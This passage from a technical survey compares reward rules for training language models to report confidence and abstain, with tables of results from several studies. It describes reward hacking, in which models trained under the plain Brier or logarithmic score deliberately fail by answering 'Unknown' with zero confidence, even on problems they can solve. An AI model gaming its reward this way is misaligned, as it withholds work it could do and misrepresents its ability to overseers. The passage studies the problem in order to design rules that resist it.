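Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had proposed the Brier score with α = 1 and proved that it rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. According to Tan and colleagues, they also tried rules open to hacking but found no clear evidence of it when they trained for correctness and confidence together on practical datasets. Tan and colleagues did find such evidence. These are some of the rules they compared, with the Brier scores shifted and rescaled so that a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0:

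| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | When deliberate failure earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | never |
| Brier score alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | on any uncertain question |
| Logarithmic score alone | ln c | ln(1 − c) | on any uncertain question |
| Logarithmic score plus 1 for correctness | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | when p is below about 0.65 |
| Brier score, α = 0.5 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | when p is below 0.5 |
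| Brier score, α = 1 | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | never |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | c | c + ln(1 − c) | never |

The first rule is safe from hacking but gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each rule for 500 steps, in groups of eight and without dividing by the standard deviation. The model wrote its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Two of the datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA asks questions about supplied passages. In a reduced version, two passages were missing from each question, and in its hard third those were the two that the model needed. The percentages of right answers after training were:

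| Rule | BigMath, easy / hard | DeepMath, easy / hard | Reduced HotpotQA, easy / hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 32 | 53 / 42 | 63 / 21 | 66 |
| Brier score alone | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic score plus 1 | 94 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 2 | 65 |
| Brier score, α = 0.5 | 95 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 53 / 10 | 65 |
| Brier score, α = 1 | 95 / 31 | 51 / 40 | 63 / 20 | 65 |
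| Equal weight on all thresholds | 95 / 32 | 33 / 29 | 61 / 19 | 64 |

With the Brier score alone, the model unlearned almost everything, including easy problems it could have solved 95 percent of the time. The logarithmic score alone had the same effect.

By the end of training, the model still sometimes abstained by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The grader counts "Unknown" as a wrong answer, so reporting zero confidence in it is safe under these rules. Removing a special abstain action doesn't stop a model that writes freely from abstaining in words. Once all eight outputs in a group do so, the question provides no more training signal, as in an all-abstain collapse.

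This is a clearer case of reward hacking than most of the collapses under a fixed abstention reward. The designers wanted correct answers with honest confidence, but the plain Brier score rewards a model more for deliberately failing a question it could almost certainly solve than for trying to answer it.

The two rules whose correctness reward was too small did much more damage on some datasets than on others, and average accuracy seems to explain the difference. Under correctness-only training, the model averaged about 68 percent on BigMath and 66 percent on HotpotQA. Both averages are above the two rules' break-even points, and the model lost little or no accuracy on these datasets under either rule. It averaged about 45 percent on DeepMath and 42 percent on the reduced HotpotQA, below both break-even points, and lost much or all of its accuracy there. Bottman and Oblomkov's ratio predicts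 the same division. The comparison is rough because these averages were measured after a training run rather than before it.

Because the odds of success varied between BigMath problems, the model kept solving about a third of the hard ones with α = 0.5, even though "Unknown" would have earned more than attempting a problem with average odds. On the reduced HotpotQA, the same rule removed 16 percent of the right answers on easy questions and 54 percent on hard ones.

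A hackable rule can also be harmless if the range of reports is limited. Tan and colleagues tested the logarithmic score at about a fifth of its usual weight. In theory, failing on purpose then increases the reward only on nearly hopeless questions, and the lowest confidence the model could express was just above the range where this happens. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only on correctness.

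### A safe rule with an overconfident model

Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rules as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training. One exception is the model trained with equal weight on all thresholds, whose accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33 percent instead of 53.

A possible reason is that the guarantee compares deliberate failure with an honest attempt, and a model at the start of training is usually overconfident. Suppose that it has a 30 percent chance on a question. The table shows how much more it earns on average by attempting the question than by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0:

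| Rule | Reports 0.3 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, α = 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.42 |
| Brier score, α = 1 | +0.09 | −0.27 |
| Brier score, α = 2 | +0.39 | +0.03 |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | +0.05 | −0.71 |

While the model still reports a confidence of 0.9, giving up earns more reward than attempting the problem under both of the safe rules that Tan and colleagues tested. With α = 1, this lasts until the reported confidence falls below 2p, or 0.6. Here too, training has to lower the confidence before the model stops making attempts. The rule with equal weights penalizes confident errors most severely, and it lost the most correct answers on DeepMath.

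Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests a second reason for a correctness weight above 1. An attempt earns more than giving up at any level of confidence, however exaggerated, if p exceeds 1/(1 + α). This threshold is one half for α = 1 and one third for α = 2.

### The confidence runs of Che and colleagues

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with α = 2 on the same mix of hard and easy factual questions that had silenced the models with an abstain option. The confidence came from a linear probe, a simple readout of the model's internal state after it has read the question. The threshold was again 0.82. Coverage here is the share of the easy questions on which the report cleared it:

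| Model | Runs | Coverage | Accuracy at the end | Mean squared error of the report at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3 | 47% → 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7B | 1 | 42% → 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The 1.5B model kept answering during training, and its accuracy rose from 43 percent. A shorter run with a different optimizer gave a weaker result. Its coverage was about 60 percent, and the squared error did not improve.

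These runs are good evidence that the design avoids the collapse, but weaker evidence that the reported confidence distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A model that answers a fraction a of the questions correctly and always reports a has an average squared error of a(1 − a). That is 0.21 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one, about the same as the trained probes, assuming that the accuracy and the error refer to the same questions. Che and colleagues give coverage for the easy questions but not for the hard ones, where the system ought to abstain.

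They acknowledge that the probe limits the smaller model. At the start, the probe cleared the threshold on fewer than half of the questions that the model got right more than 90 percent of the time. The 7B model's probe fitted its calibration data about nine times better, but its initial coverage was no higher.

A simpler alternative, which Che and colleagues didn't test, is to train only for right answers and fit the confidence readout afterwards. They say this would also avoid the collapse, since the model still has to answer everything in training.

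### Objections to the design

A probe requires access to numbers inside the model, so most users would rely on the confidence the model states in words. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that stated confidence. A model can be firmly committed to a wrong answer, and if its stated confidence measures that commitment, a confidence threshold will accept the wrong answers the model is most committed to.

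Training against real grades should weaken the link to commitment, because a committed wrong answer loses the most points. Che and colleagues didn't test this with confidence stated in words. Tan and colleagues trained stated confidence and tested it on BigMath. It matched the model's accuracy well under two of the safe rules, the Brier score with α = 1 and the rule with equal weight on all thresholds. Training for correctness alone left the model clearly overconfident, and a third safe rule did only slightly better because it penalizes overconfidence lightly. So stated confidence can be trained with a suitable rule, at least on mathematics similar to the training problems.

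The confidence report also reflects the grader's mistakes, because the model learns to report the chance that the grader will accept an answer. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on a question and the grader rejects one right answer in ten. A well-trained report would be 0.81, just below the threshold for λ = 4.5, so the system would withhold an answer it should give. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, since a language-model judge that gives credit for hedged text would distort the score.

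Dividing by the standard deviation also biases the reported confidence, by an amount that shrinks as the group size grows. Che and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the division out, as Tan and colleagues did.

Requiring an answer to every question doesn't suit some tasks. If a question lacks necessary information, any specific answer is a guess. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with full confidence, or speculate with near-zero confidence and point out what is missing. The first option works only if the grader knows which questions are defective and marks that reply correct. Their theory also assumes that an answer is either completely right or completely wrong, which is rarely true of long reports or advice.

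A further drawback is cost. A system that decides after the answer is complete pays for all the reasoning behind answers it then withholds.

### Abstaining in the middle of the reasoning

The stopping rule of Davidov and colleagues addresses that problem and also takes the decision to abstain away from the language model. They train a small separate network, with roughly 10,000 parameters, to predict from the model's internal state at every token whether the final answer will be right. In use, the system stops the response as soon as the prediction falls below the abstention reward. The reward is only a threshold, so changing it requires no retraining. Because the language model never receives the reward, it can't learn to abstain in order to collect it.

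The timing of the decision to abstain also matters. Che and colleagues' probe reads the model's state before it has written anything, so it can't detect mistakes made during the solution. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect predictions, deciding whether to abstain throughout the response never gives a lower average reward than deciding from the question alone.

They tested the rule on two mathematics sets with versions of Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. The advantage was largest on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. When the system abstained on 90 percent of them, the accuracy of the remaining answers was:

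| Model | Without abstention | Other methods | Stopping in mid-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% (best of them) | 91% |

Reading part of the response before deciding whether to abstain uses some of the computation that an immediate refusal would save. At 10 percent abstention, the rule saved 63 to 86 percent as many tokens as methods that decide from the question alone, rising to 92 to 95 percent at 90 percent abstention.

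The accuracy figures again leave out the correct answers lost to abstention. Per hundred problems, the number solved drops from 16 to about 6 for Phi-3 and from 43 to about 9 for Qwen2.5 when abstention is allowed. Such a high threshold makes sense only if a person or a stronger model takes over the problems the system declines.
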